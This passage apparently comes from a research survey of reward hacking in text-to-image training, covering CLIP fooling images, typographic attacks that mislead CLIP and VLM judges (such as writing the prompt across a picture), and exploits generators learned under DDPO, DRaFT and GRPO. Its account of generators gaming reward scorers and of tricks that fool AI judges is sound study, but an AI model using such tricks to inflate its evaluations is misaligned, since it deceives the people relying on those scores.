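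| Search | What the picture looks like | Cosine with the ten titles | Photographs outscored, 25 targeted classes | Photographs outscored, 975 other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, from noise | Noise | 0.54–0.55 | 99.92% | 87.3% |
| Gradient, from a real picture | The original with unnatural patterns | 0.45–0.49 | 99.76% | 88.6% |
| Evolutionary, scores only | Unrecognisable | 0.32–0.38 | 97.92% | 74.0% |

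The last column is perhaps the most surprising, because the search never used those 975 labels. Freiberger and colleagues suspected that the pictures also score highly on captions related to the ones they were optimised for, and tested this with subtypes of "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" and "musical instrument". They optimised a picture for half the subtypes of a word, and it scored only slightly lower on most of the other half. Even a picture optimised for all 1,000 ImageNet classes scored at least as high as most of the photographs.

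The team attributes this to the modality gap, the separation between the regions that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy. Because of this gap, even an ordinary picture that matches its caption well has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. An unusual picture's vector can therefore lie closer to the captions than any ordinary picture's does.

A short calculation shows why one picture can be close to so many captions. Let $\hat f_1,\dots,\hat f_n$ be the captions' vectors, scaled to length 1, and $\bar f$ their average. A picture with unit vector $\hat g$ has an average cosine of $\hat g\cdot\bar f$ with them, which is largest when $\hat g$ points along $\bar f$. The maximum is the length of $\bar f$, and

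$$\|\bar f\|^2=\frac1n+\left(1-\frac1n\right)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the average cosine between two different captions. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the ceiling would be 0.74 for ten captions and 0.71 for a thousand. Adding captions costs little as long as they resemble one another, and a further caption that resembles them will also score highly. The calculation gives only a ceiling, since there may be no picture with exactly that vector.

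Other networks share this weakness. The search that starts from a real picture produced images that clearly outscored photographs on BLIP, the type of network ImageReward was built from, and on SigLIP, a later variant of CLIP. A CLIP model with an older image-encoder design was somewhat harder to fool, and the fooling images only matched the scores of real photographs.

Freiberger and colleagues also tried to repair the encoder. They moved the image and text vectors towards each other by a quarter of the distance between their centres, an amount chosen to preserve the encoder's accuracy. The existing fooling pictures then outscored only 1% to 3% of photographs, but new pictures found by searching against the altered encoder outscored 39% to 63%, depending on the search method. In another attempt, they retrained the encoder on ImageNet while continually updating a fooling picture, and trained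 it to match such pictures to a special label. The encoder learned to reject the old fooling pictures, but a new search found one that scored about as well as the average photograph.

A defence therefore has to be tested against attacks made after the repair. So does a repaired reward model, because a new generator will be trained against the repaired version, not the old one. The team's detector, a separate network that told altered pictures from originals with 99% accuracy, has not been tested this way. It was trained and tested on the same kind of attack.

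### Fooling pictures that fail in greyscale

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FoCLIP*, tried to make the fooling pictures look better. They maximised the average cosine directly, with penalties for uneven scores across captions and for pixel values outside a set range. They report an average score gain of 42.7% on the painting titles when starting from a picture of sunflowers, with a highest single cosine of 0.709, for the "Mona Lisa". On ImageNet classes the average gain was 27.3%. They judged the pictures' clarity by eye, so the evidence that quality survived is weaker than the evidence for the score gains.

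Chen and colleagues also found that the fooling pictures' scores depend heavily on colour. Converting these pictures to greyscale cut their scores by 63.2% on average, against 8.5% for the originals. A person would recognise the subject of either picture just as easily in grey. They suggest that CLIP relied on colour when it learned to match pictures with text. Their analysis also suggests that the limit on pixel values pushes the attack towards fine colour patterns, to which CLIP is especially sensitive.

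They turned this into a detector. For captions $c_1,\dots,c_n$, it measures

$$D(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left|s(c_i,x)-s(c_i,\text{grey}(x))\right|,$$

and flags a high-scoring picture if both $D(x)$ and its ratio to the original score exceed set thresholds. The detection rate was 91%, a figure that the paper calls accuracy in one place and precision in another. The team adjusted the thresholds on the same pictures that gave this result, so a fresh set would probably give a lower one. They also say that the method may not carry over to other attacks, particularly those that raise the score only a little.

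The greyscale test works much as AugCLIP does, by making a harmless alteration that destroys the pattern that raised the score. CLIPMasterPrints are fragile too. Blurring any one patch of the painting picture lowered its scores by 0.1 to 0.2. This kind of check would miss an exploit that survives recolouring, resizing and small shifts, as legible writing does.

### Written words as evidence

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied individual units in CLIP's image encoder and found many that respond to the same idea in several forms. One responds to pictures of spiders, the comic-book character Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$". OpenAI's summary of the research, *Multimodal neurons*, reports that adding "$$$" to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. The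 team called this a typographic attack.

To measure how often such attacks work, Goh and colleagues pasted a short text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing 7% to 8% of the pixels, and classified the results with a simple classifier fitted to CLIP's features. The word "trash" changed the top answer to "waste container" in 95.4% of cases, and "shark" changed it to "great white shark" in 62.2%. The word "meow", which names only the sound the animal makes, produced "Siamese cat" in 46.5%. When the word "pizza" covered a photograph of a chihuahua, the probability of "pizza" rose to 83.7% and that of "Chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* notes that a six-year-old could carry out such an attack, which requires no access to the network.

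The likely cause is CLIP's training data. If a picture is a book cover and its caption gives the title, reading the title is enough to match the two. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) measured how common such overlap is in LAION-2B, a set of about two billion captioned web images. Text-recognition software found writing in 54.6% of the images, and in about three-fifths of those, at least one written word also appeared in the caption.

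They then painted over the writing and scored the images again with OpenAI's CLIP. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over similarly shaped areas chosen at random lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words.

Lin and colleagues also trained small CLIP models from scratch on selections of 3 million pairs. A model trained on randomly chosen pairs classified 20.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Accuracy rose to 22.8% when none of the training images contained writing and fell to 7.1% when all of them did. When every word of every caption also appeared in its image, accuracy was 1.2%, though the model could still match words written in images with text. An encoder trained on such data can evidently do well at its training task while learning very little about what objects look like.

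When CLIP is used to filter training data, encoders trained on that data can inherit its tendency to be misled by written words. LAION kept only image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored above 0.28, and images containing their own captions tend to pass. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) compares encoders with the same design but different training data. On its typographic test, an encoder trained on an unfiltered web collection was right 88.7% of the time, while one trained on the part of that collection that OpenAI's CLIP had scored highly was right 71.2% of the time.

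### Tests on newer encoders and VLM judges

The SCAM test consists of 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The encoder has to choose between the object's name and the written word. A control version covers the writing with the note's own colour. Across 99 encoders, the real notes lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. Digitally added words lowered it by 36 points, so cheaper synthetic tests seem a reasonable, though slightly harder, substitute for handwriting.

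| Model | Accuracy without the word | Accuracy with the word |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| CLIP trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B/32 | 98.5% | 74.7% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

OpenAI's original encoder picked the written word about twice as often as the object. This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' conclusion that encoders trained on LAION-2B have a stronger bias towards text than OpenAI's, but the two tests measure different things. Lin and colleagues showed the encoders words on blank backgrounds, which tests how well they read. In SCAM, an object competes with the word, and an encoder that reads well may still give the object more weight. The number of parameters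 made no noticeable difference, but larger writing misled the encoders more.

The last four rows are VLMs. All the LLaVA models use the encoder in the first row, yet their accuracy with the word is much higher, especially when the language model is large. Westerhoff and colleagues infer that a strong language model can compensate for a weak encoder. When they replaced only LLaVA's encoder with one that had done better on their test, the model did not become clearly more robust, and its overall performance fell.

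SCAM's two-way choice is also somewhat artificial. The best description of the picture might be "a clock beside a note that says taxi", which isn't one of the options. A reward model is similarly restricted, since it can only score the picture against the prompt it is given.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, tested VLMs in a role much closer to that of a reward model. They took 500 prompts, changed some details so that many pictures would match the original prompts poorly, and generated the pictures with DALL-E 3. A prompt for three flamingos in a meadow might yield four flamingos in a rainforest. People rated how well each picture matched the original prompt from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.57. Eight VLMs then scored each picture before and after changes that should not improve the match. These included extra brightness, black borders, boxes drawn around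 objects, the label "Reference Image", a keyword from the prompt, and the whole prompt written across the picture.

All eight judges gave higher scores to manipulated pictures. Writing the whole prompt on the picture worked most consistently, raising scores for every judge and every type of picture. GPT-4o was affected too, although it lost less than three points in SCAM, so it can apparently name an object correctly despite a misleading label and still give too much credit to a picture with the prompt written on it. GPT-4o-mini did better than GPT-4o in some conditions, so a larger model was not always safer. Hwang and colleagues found that instructions warning the judges helped only partly, that judges comparing two pictures were also vulnerable, and that combining several tricks raised scores further.

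These judges date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool, but typographic attacks still impaired VLMs in 2026. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) substantially improved several recent VLMs' answers to questions about pictures with misleading text by switching off the parts of the image encoder that mainly carry information about written words.

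### What a more robust encoder would have to resist

Several defences locate the components of the encoder that read text in images. *Dyslexify* (2025) presents one that suppresses these components when the encoder runs, with no further training. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) argues that Dyslexify's search relies on attention weights (which record how strongly parts of the network draw on one another) and becomes less reliable in deeper networks. The 2026 paper proposes a way to find the components without labelled examples.

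Removing an encoder's ability to read hurts image generation, because many prompts ask for text such as a shop sign or a book title. Lin and colleagues found that training BLIP on images with writing raised its accuracy on questions about text in pictures from 15.4% to 19.1%, but made it worse at captioning ordinary photographs. They also trained a CLIP model on 107 million images without detected text. Its average cosine similarity for pictures of isolated words was 0.16, compared with 0.32 for OpenAI's CLIP. It also classified fewer ImageNet photographs correctly (52.6% compared with 63.3%), though OpenAI's model had about four times as much training data.

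Adversarial training is a defence against pixel attacks. At each update, an attack finds the small change to a picture that moves its vector the most, and training then pulls the vector back. With $\phi_0$ for the original encoder and $\phi$ for the new one, a common form of the objective is

$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\right\|^2\right].$$

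The new encoder should give a slightly altered picture the same vector that the original encoder gave the clean picture. This usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures, because the encoder has to ignore fine detail that is sometimes informative. The protection covers only changes up to size $\epsilon$. Handwriting changes the pixels it covers by far more than that, and a generator's picture is not a slightly altered copy of a clean original. An encoder could therefore pass every small-change test and still overrate a picture of a turtle with a large "6" beside it.

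An encoder that resists attacks on single images may also still provide a poor reward. Freiberger and colleagues tested their repaired encoders on new fooling images but didn't train a generator against those encoders. Kim and Sim address the reward itself by flattening the score's gradients during training.

### From fooling pictures to trained generators

A pixel attack proves that a scorer makes errors, but not that a generator will produce images that trigger them, because training adjusts the generator's weights rather than individual pixels. Freiberger and colleagues' results suggest that their fooling images are far from ordinary ones. The attack worked poorly when changes were limited to 10 levels per colour value. With a limit of 15, the image still looked like the original to a person, but the cosine similarity between the two images' CLIP vectors was only 0.29.

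Two of the experiments restricted the search to images that a generator's components can produce. Searching BigGAN's codes produced the dog that scored as a cat, and an evolutionary search using Stable Diffusion's decoder produced an unrecognisable picture that outscored real paintings. The evolutionary search used only scores, as policy-gradient training does, although it needed 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates each. But it skipped the denoising process, and a decoder will turn almost any code into pixels, including codes that denoising would hardly ever produce.

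The noise picture's cosines with the painting titles were about 0.25 higher than the real paintings'. With the plain cosine as the reward and $\beta=0.02$, the formula for training with a KL penalty implies that such a picture would become about 270,000 times as common relative to one that scores like the real paintings. A generator that has learned from photographs and artworks surely produces that kind of noise far less than once in 270,000 pictures, so it would stay rare even after training. Without a penalty, the formula no longer implies this. Pixel attacks are then a more relevant warning for reward-gradient training, which can move towards such a picture without sampling it first.

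Written words are much closer than adversarial images to what generators already produce, since more than half of the images in LAION-2B contain writing. Words can also raise the score a lot. For one test, Lin and colleagues collected a million web images whose cosine similarity with their captions fell by more than 0.2 when the words shared with the caption were painted over. If an image with the prompt's subject written out scored 0.2 higher than one that correctly depicted it, it would have the same lead as the numeral in the turtle example. At $\beta=0.02$, that numeral became more common than the correct picture despite starting out 10,000 times rarer.

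## First reports of exploits in trained generators

The first evidence that generators learn such exploits came from papers about training methods. Researchers trained a generator with a new method and noticed that some of its pictures had gone wrong. These reports establish that an exploit can occur with a particular generator and reward, but the researchers seldom counted how often it occurred, and they chose which pictures to print.

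### DDPO and the written number

Black and colleagues used their policy-gradient method, DDPO, to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 without a KL penalty. Four separate runs rewarded higher LAION aesthetic scores, greater similarity between LLaVA's caption and the prompt, smaller JPEG files, and larger JPEG files. Each round of training used 256 new pictures.

The counting exploit appeared when Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained with the LLaVA reward on prompts of the form "n animals". In the published example, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above a group of eight turtles. The model could barely spell, but the lettering was apparently close enough to "six turtles" to fool LLaVA. Some earlier samples must have contained marks a little like the right words, and these presumably scored slightly better than the rest. Black and colleagues recognised the result as a typographic attack, like the one that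 makes CLIP classify a chihuahua as a pizza when the image is labelled "pizza".

They give this as an example, without reporting how many pictures contained writing or how much the writing raised the score. They also didn't test whether the writing itself earned the reward, which they could have done easily by painting over the letters and scoring the pictures again.

The same reward worked much better for prompts that combined one of 45 animals with one of three activities: riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. With training, the pictures came to match these prompts far more closely. The generator had never managed "a dolphin riding a bike" before training, so training on that prompt alone would have given it no successes to reinforce, and the improvement had to come from other prompts. It also carried over to new combinations, such as a duck taking an exam. LLaVA's captions therefore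 gave a usable signal about activities but a poor one about numbers, perhaps because recognising a bicycle is easier than counting eight turtles.

### Why the animals became cartoons

Nearly all the pictures of animals and activities also became more cartoon-like or artistic, although the reward did not specify a style. Black and colleagues offer two possible explanations. In the generator's original training data, a bear washing dishes is more likely to be a cartoon than a photograph. LLaVA, which judged the pictures, may also recognise simple cartoons more easily.

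The training data could produce this drift even if the judge had no preference for cartoons. Suppose that 80 of the reference model's first 100 pictures look like photographs and 20 look like cartoons, and that 4 of the photographs and 8 of the cartoons match the prompt. A judge that rewarded every matching picture equally would reinforce 12 pictures, 8 of them cartoons. The share of cartoons would rise from a fifth to about two-thirds without any error in the score.

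Two tests could help show whether the judge or the training data caused the drift toward cartoons. The first would compare the judge's scores for photographs and cartoons that people consider equally good matches for the same prompt. If the cartoons scored higher on average, the judge would be at least partly responsible. The second would train the generator on subjects that people usually photograph, such as a dog on a lawn. These pictures should mostly remain photographic if the training data caused the drift, but should drift toward cartoons like the others if the judge favours cartoons.

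Black and colleagues ran neither test, and their project page mentions only the training data. If the drift came from the training data, using a different judge would not correct it, but asking for "a photograph of" the scene might.

### Drawings and noise

Under the aesthetic reward, the generator turned natural-looking pictures of animals into artistic drawings. In a blog post, Black and colleagues describe many of these as minimalist black-and-white line drawings and conclude that the predictor gives higher scores to this style. The drift may reflect the raters' taste for artworks rather than an error in the predictor. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) reports that the original implementation of DDPO's aesthetic reward contained a bug, and it uses results that Black reran. The bug may have affected some of the early pictures.

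The file-size rewards are measured exactly by a program, with no learned scorer. Rewarded for small files, the generator removed backgrounds and smoothed what remained. When large files earned the reward, it added sharp edges and fine noise, which JPEG compresses badly, until the animals disappeared and only noise remained. Scoring errors can't explain these results, so training can evidently ruin pictures just because the score leaves out what makes them worth looking at.

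This isn't strictly reward hacking, because nobody proposed file size as a measure of quality, but it resembles what happened with the other rewards. Black and colleagues report on their project page that the generator eventually destroyed any meaningful content on all the objectives. Their paper illustrates only the noise and the written numbers.

### An early cross-check, and checkpoints chosen by eye

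Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 against ImageReward on four prompts, again without a KL penalty, and scored 50 samples per prompt with a different scorer, the aesthetic predictor. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to drop within 25,000 reward queries, which they interpret as significant over-optimisation. They add that the over-optimisation was neither severe nor unreasonably fast, and their sample pictures at 20,000 queries still looked good.

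The drop is weak evidence of an exploit. The aesthetic predictor does not measure whether the number of wolves is correct, and a picture with four wolves may be harder to compose well than one with two. The other three prompts showed no comparable drop.

For the pictures in the paper, Black and colleagues looked through each run's saved checkpoints and chose the last one before the generator began to deteriorate. They were open about this, and explained that no general method for preventing over-optimisation existed. The printed pictures therefore show each method at about its best, but not how long it stayed there or whether another person would have chosen the same checkpoint.

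Pictures can also deteriorate without any exploit. Image generators usually make one prediction that uses the prompt and one that ignores it, then exaggerate the difference between them to follow the prompt more closely. Black and colleagues found that performance collapsed after the first round of training if they trained only the prediction that used the prompt, probably because the two predictions were no longer compatible. They fixed this by training on the combined prediction.

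### DRaFT and its reward-specific styles

DRaFT, a method from Clark and colleagues, trains an image generator with the gradients of a reward score. Backpropagating through all 50 denoising steps made the gradients explode, so the better versions use only the last few steps or just the final one. The training still affects more than the end of the denoising process, since the trained weights had to be used for at least 10 to 20 steps before the images changed substantially.

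DRaFT raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO on the same generator and 45 animal prompts that Black and colleagues used. The images improved at first, then collapsed into very similar, high-scoring ones. Clark and colleagues call this reward hacking, but even a perfect measure of aesthetic quality would eventually cause such a collapse if nothing else limited the training.

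They tried to prevent it in two ways. Randomly switching off parts of the aesthetic predictor during training didn't help, even when they switched off 95% of it. Adding a reward for differences between the pictures in a batch made the pictures more varied, but lowered their aesthetic scores and could make them overly stylised. The generator could also raise this extra reward in unwanted ways.

Clark and colleagues also trained separate generators against the aesthetic score, PickScore and HPS v2, and compared pictures made from the same starting noise. The three rewards led to clearly different styles. HPS v2 generally made pictures more colourful and less photorealistic. A generator trained on a weighted mixture of all three rewards produced detailed pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

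The HPS v2 scores suggest that training exploited the scorer. Seven other generators in the comparison had average scores between 0.2355 (GLIDE) and 0.2786. Stable Diffusion 1.4 started at 0.2695 and reached 0.3536 after training against HPS v2, so its lead over the best of the others was larger than the gap between the best and worst of them. Better pictures alone are unlikely to explain such a large gain. Training against PickScore instead raised the HPS v2 score to only 0.2870, about a fifth of the gain, but the two scorers also reward different qualities, which would limit the transfer even without exploits.

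Clark and colleagues also briefly tried the plain CLIP score as a reward, on the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes". The score rose, but the pictures got worse after many training steps. When trained on the mixture of preference rewards, the generator almost always drew the raccoon correctly, while the original generator did so less than half the time. For this prompt, the preference rewards seem to have guided the content better than the CLIP score did, though they also pushed the style towards heavy detail.

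Clark and colleagues also deliberately trained the generator to make adversarial images, so that a fixed image classifier would label its pictures of a bear, a dog or a mouse as "cat". The generator kept the animals' shapes but gave them cat-like textures. These textures were visible, unlike the nearly invisible changes made by attacks that alter pixels directly, which suggests that exploits learned through a generator's weights can look quite different from pixel attacks.

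### Scaling back the trained weights

DRaFT leaves the generator's original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, a technique called LoRA. For a layer with original weights $W_0$ and input $x$, the output becomes

$$h=W_0x+\alpha\,BAx,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the small trained matrices and training uses $\alpha=1$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 restores the reference model. Values in between give pictures that change smoothly from the original style to the trained one, so a developer can weaken an exploit after training without starting again. For the mixture of rewards, Clark and colleagues used $\alpha=0.75$.

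They compared scaling the weights with stopping early and with a KL penalty, training against HPS v2 and measuring the results with PickScore. Scaling worked best. It also needs no retraining to adjust, whereas the KL penalty needed a new training run for each strength. The comparison is limited, however, because PickScore and HPS v2 both come from the same version of CLIP and may share some of its errors, and because the KL penalty covered only the last denoising step. Scaling also weakens everything that training added. If the generator had learned to draw raccoons correctly and to oversaturate them, a smaller $\alpha$ would reduce both effects.

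### Later reports on stronger generators

In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, with policy-gradient methods and no KL penalty. The rewards were PickScore, GenEval (an automatic check of the number, colour and position of objects) and the accuracy of text in the picture. They then scored the pictures with three held-out scorers, including the VLM-based UnifiedReward. The results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 were as follows.

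| Reward used in training | Score on that reward, before and after | HPS v2 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.293 | 1.06 | 3.31 |
| GenEval | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.236 | 0.85 | 3.05 |
| Text accuracy | 0.58 → 0.94 | 0.274 | 0.82 | 3.07 |
| PickScore | 21.5 → 23.1 | 0.329 | 1.40 | 3.46 |

Under the text reward, lettering filled more of the picture as training went on, until little of the scene remained. Some runs with FLUX.1-dev produced horizontal and vertical stripes. For the GenEval and text rewards, all three held-out scorers gave lower scores after training.

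PickScore is the more worrying case, because all three held-out scores rose even though the sample pictures show nearly identical faces from different random starts and bodies with distorted proportions. A scorer that rates one picture at a time can't detect that faces repeat across pictures. It could in principle detect a distorted body, but these scorers either missed the distortions or gave more weight to other improvements. Wang, Liang and colleagues present these runs as a contrast to their own remedy, so the examples may be worse than average.

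*FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained FLUX.1-dev directly on the gradients of HPSv3. The HPSv3 score rose from 8.71 to 12.21, but the sample pictures are oversaturated and have unnatural fine-grained artifacts. The evidence of damage comes from these pictures, because scores on two tests of prompt-following also rose, from 51.84 to 58.50 on UniGen-Bench and from 76.74 to 82.15 on DPG-Bench. The paper describes a significant decline on both tests, but the trained generator scored below several generators trained in other ways, including with the team's own method, rather than below the original.

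The same experiments show that a high score didn't require these artifacts. Ma, Li and colleagues combined the HPSv3 reward with a second network that learned, throughout training, to distinguish the generator's pictures from 13,000 made by a stronger generator. The oversaturation and artifacts largely disappeared, and the HPSv3 score rose further, to 12.94. Policy-gradient training against HPSv3 alone reached 12.56, with better prompt-following than the reward-gradient run, which had apparently settled on a poor solution even as scored by HPSv3.

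In another experiment, they fitted a new reward model to just 13,000 pairs and trained the generator using its gradients. This time the held-out scores fell even though the training reward kept rising. HPSv3 dropped from 10.18 after 50 steps to 8.90 after 400.

In experiments by He and colleagues, policy-gradient training of FLUX.1-dev against HPS v2 clearly improved the pictures but also added unnecessary or unwanted details. *E-GRPO* (2026) reports that pictures were oversaturated when HPS was the only reward, and added a CLIP reward to counter this. Even then, human faces or humanoid shapes sometimes appeared where they didn't belong, for example with the prompt "A jellyfish sleeping in a space station pod."

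*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) also reports people appearing in images when the prompts didn't mention them, although it used a quite different scorer, which evaluates the generator's compressed internal version of the image instead of the finished pixels. The people appeared late in training, together with a drift towards animation. That drift occurred without LLaVA's captions, so a model's ability to interpret cartoons easily can't be the only cause of such changes. Neither paper explains why the people appear. Perhaps the pictures raters preferred often contained attractive faces, but nobody has tested this explanation.

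Noise in generated pictures may also arise without using the scorer's derivatives. Policy-gradient training adds noise to a flow-matching generator's steps, and some of it can remain in the finished picture. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes an argument that reward models may treat this leftover noise as texture and score it higher. Training would then reinforce the noise.

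### Which exploits recur

| Change in the pictures | Rewards | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger or oversaturated colour | HPS, HPS v2, HPSv3 | Clark and colleagues; *E-GRPO*; Ma, Li and colleagues |
| Unwanted detail | HPS v2; mixture of preference rewards and aesthetic score | He and colleagues; Clark and colleagues |
| Drawings, cartoons or animation | LLaVA captions; aesthetic score; scorer of internal pictures | Black and colleagues; *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* |
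| Noise, stripes or fine artifacts | File size; HPSv3; rewards for checkable content | Black and colleagues; Clark and colleagues; Ma, Li and colleagues; Wang, Liang and colleagues |
| Nearly identical pictures or faces | Aesthetic score; PickScore | Clark and colleagues; Wang, Liang and colleagues |
| Uninvited people | HPS with CLIP; scorer of internal pictures | *E-GRPO*; *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* |
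| Distorted bodies | PickScore | Wang, Liang and colleagues |
| Lettering that fills the picture | Text accuracy | Wang, Liang and colleagues |
| A written number instead of the right count | LLaVA captions | Black and colleagues |

The first six kinds of change each appear in more than one report, and the last three in only one. *NormGuard* (2026) also lists over-sharpening and unnatural lighting when the reward is PickScore or HPS, but it is summarising earlier papers here, so this isn't a separate case.

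Strong colour is perhaps the most informative of the recurring changes. It appeared with both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the much stronger FLUX.1-dev, so better generators haven't eliminated it. It also appeared with both the CLIP-based HPS v2 and the VLM-based HPSv3, so replacing the encoder evidently didn't remove it. The cause is more likely to be people's liking for vivid pictures, which both scorers would have learned, than a peculiarity of CLIP.

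An exploit that appears in only one report isn't necessarily rare. Writing the number in the picture works only when the prompts ask for a count and the judge can read text, and few of the other runs met both conditions. GenEval checks the number of objects in the picture, so a generator trained against it would probably gain nothing by writing "six".

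## A controlled comparison of the exploits each reward produces

Exploits from separate reports are hard to compare because the training runs usually differed in generator and method as well as in reward. Hong and colleagues kept the generator fixed and varied the reward. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, an autoregressive generator with about a billion parameters, under four reward settings and tracked scores from the same eight scorers throughout every run. They repeated the comparison on the 7-billion-parameter version.

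### Four rewards on one generator

The first reward was HPS, the CLIP-based preference reward. The second came from Grounding DINO, an object detector that locates a named object in the picture. The third, called ORM (output reward model), was a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches the whole prompt, with the probability of "yes" as its score. The fourth combined HPS with the detector. Each run made three passes over the training prompts, or about 3,000 steps.

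The prompts came from *T2I-R1* (2025), which had trained Janus-Pro-7B against mixtures of similar rewards. That paper also gives a formula for turning a detector's output into a score, and Hong and colleagues' detector reward probably works in much the same way. When the prompt describes a position, the score is

$$R_{\text{det}}=0.6\,R_{\text{spatial}}+0.4\times\frac{\text{objects found}}{\text{objects named}}.$$

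The spatial part is 1 if the objects lie in the right direction from each other and far enough apart, and 0 if the direction is wrong. When the prompt gives a number, the detector's count has to match it. For other prompts, the objects only have to be present.

For the prompt "a photo of a cup above a tennis racket", an image with the cup well above the racket gets full marks with any background or none. A bent racket doesn't lower the score as long as the detector still recognises it, and a second racket may not either, because the prompt gives no number. If the cup is above the racket but too close to it, the spatial score equals the overlap between their boxes, so objects that partly merge score higher than objects that only touch.

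### What each reward did to the pictures

Each run mainly raised the scores closest to its own reward. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score, while the detector's score and other measures of prompt match fell. Training on the detector or ORM raised that reward's own score and lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a VLM-based measure of image quality. PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (another VLM's estimate of prompt match) did not rise consistently under any reward. If the pictures had improved overall, at least one of these three should have risen.

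HPS led to vivid colours, dramatic lighting and rich backgrounds, as Hong and colleagues summarise on a poster, and then to oversaturated and over-stylised images. The detector and ORM led to plain, flat, less varied scenes built around the objects named in the prompt. This is expected, since the detector does not score backgrounds and ORM was trained on prompts that were mostly about objects.

The published curves for HPS stop at step 1,200 because the metrics began to collapse soon afterwards. If the HPS score also collapsed, the cause was probably unstable training, because an exploit would have kept the score high. The changes in colour and object accuracy came before the collapse and are better evidence of an exploit.

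Training on HPS doesn't always reduce object accuracy. In *T2I-R1*, 1,600 steps on HPS alone raised Janus-Pro-7B's score on a spatial-relations test from 0.206 to 0.238, and on a colour test from 0.636 to 0.813. In that experiment, the generator wrote a description of the scene before drawing it, and training included a KL penalty. Hong and colleagues don't report their KL setting, so it isn't clear whether their runs lost accuracy because of the reward or because the KL penalty was weak or absent.

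### HPS and the detector together

The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains on both kinds of score, but the pictures remained oversaturated. The arithmetic of GRPO suggests why, provided that Hong and colleagues used GRPO and averaged the two scores, as *T2I-R1* did. Suppose that every picture in a group gets the same detector score $D$, while the HPS scores $H_i$ differ. The advantage of picture $i$ is then

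$$A_i=\frac{\tfrac12(H_i+D)-\tfrac12(\bar H+D)}{\tfrac12\,\text{std}(H)}=\frac{H_i-\bar H}{\text{std}(H)},$$

which is exactly the advantage it would get from HPS alone. Such groups may be common, because the detector often gives two pictures for the same prompt identical scores. When the detector does tell the pictures apart, its score can change by several tenths, while HPS typically changes by a few hundredths or less, so the detector largely decides the ranking. The combined reward therefore puts the right objects in the picture first, and then pushes the colours almost as hard as HPS would by itself.

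*T2I-R1* includes a small human test of the same combination. Eight graduate students ranked pictures from four differently trained generators by visual appeal, with 3 points for first place and none for last. HPS plus the detector averaged 1.94 points. Two generators trained on single rewards averaged 1.78 and 0.22, though the paper's table and text differ on which rewards these were. Neither was HPS, so the test can't show that adding a detector to HPS makes the pictures more appealing.

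### Whether training caused the defects

Under all four settings, Hong and colleagues found warped objects, duplicated limbs and fused objects, such as a human body with a bear's head. The detector's rule for nearby objects could encourage fusion, but fused objects also appeared in runs without the detector, so it can't be the only cause. Hong and colleagues call these defects a universal failure of current rewards and a deeper form of reward hacking.

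There is good evidence that the rewards fail to remove defects, but much weaker evidence that training on them creates defects. Janus-Pro is a fairly weak generator that presumably drew some warped rackets before this training, and the main set of sample pictures doesn't include any from the untrained version. Hong and colleagues also don't count how often each kind of defect occurred before and after training.

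EvalAlign, a benchmark on which a VLM judges how faithfully pictures represent reality, gives some indication. The untrained 1B generator scored 0.764, and the four trained versions scored between 0.756 and 0.784. For the 7B generator, the score was 0.869 before training and between 0.854 and 0.896 afterwards. These small changes in both directions suggest that training mostly left the defects alone. (The 7B figures for the detector and for HPS plus the detector are identical, both with and without the remedy described below, so at least one row is probably a copying error.)

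### The test on 202 pairs

Hong and colleagues tested whether the scorers detect defects, using the 202 pairs of sound and defective pictures on which HPS did barely better than chance. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt. A scorer got 1 point for scoring the sound picture higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for scoring the defective picture higher.

| Scorer | Sound picture higher | Tie | Defective picture higher | Accuracy |
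|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

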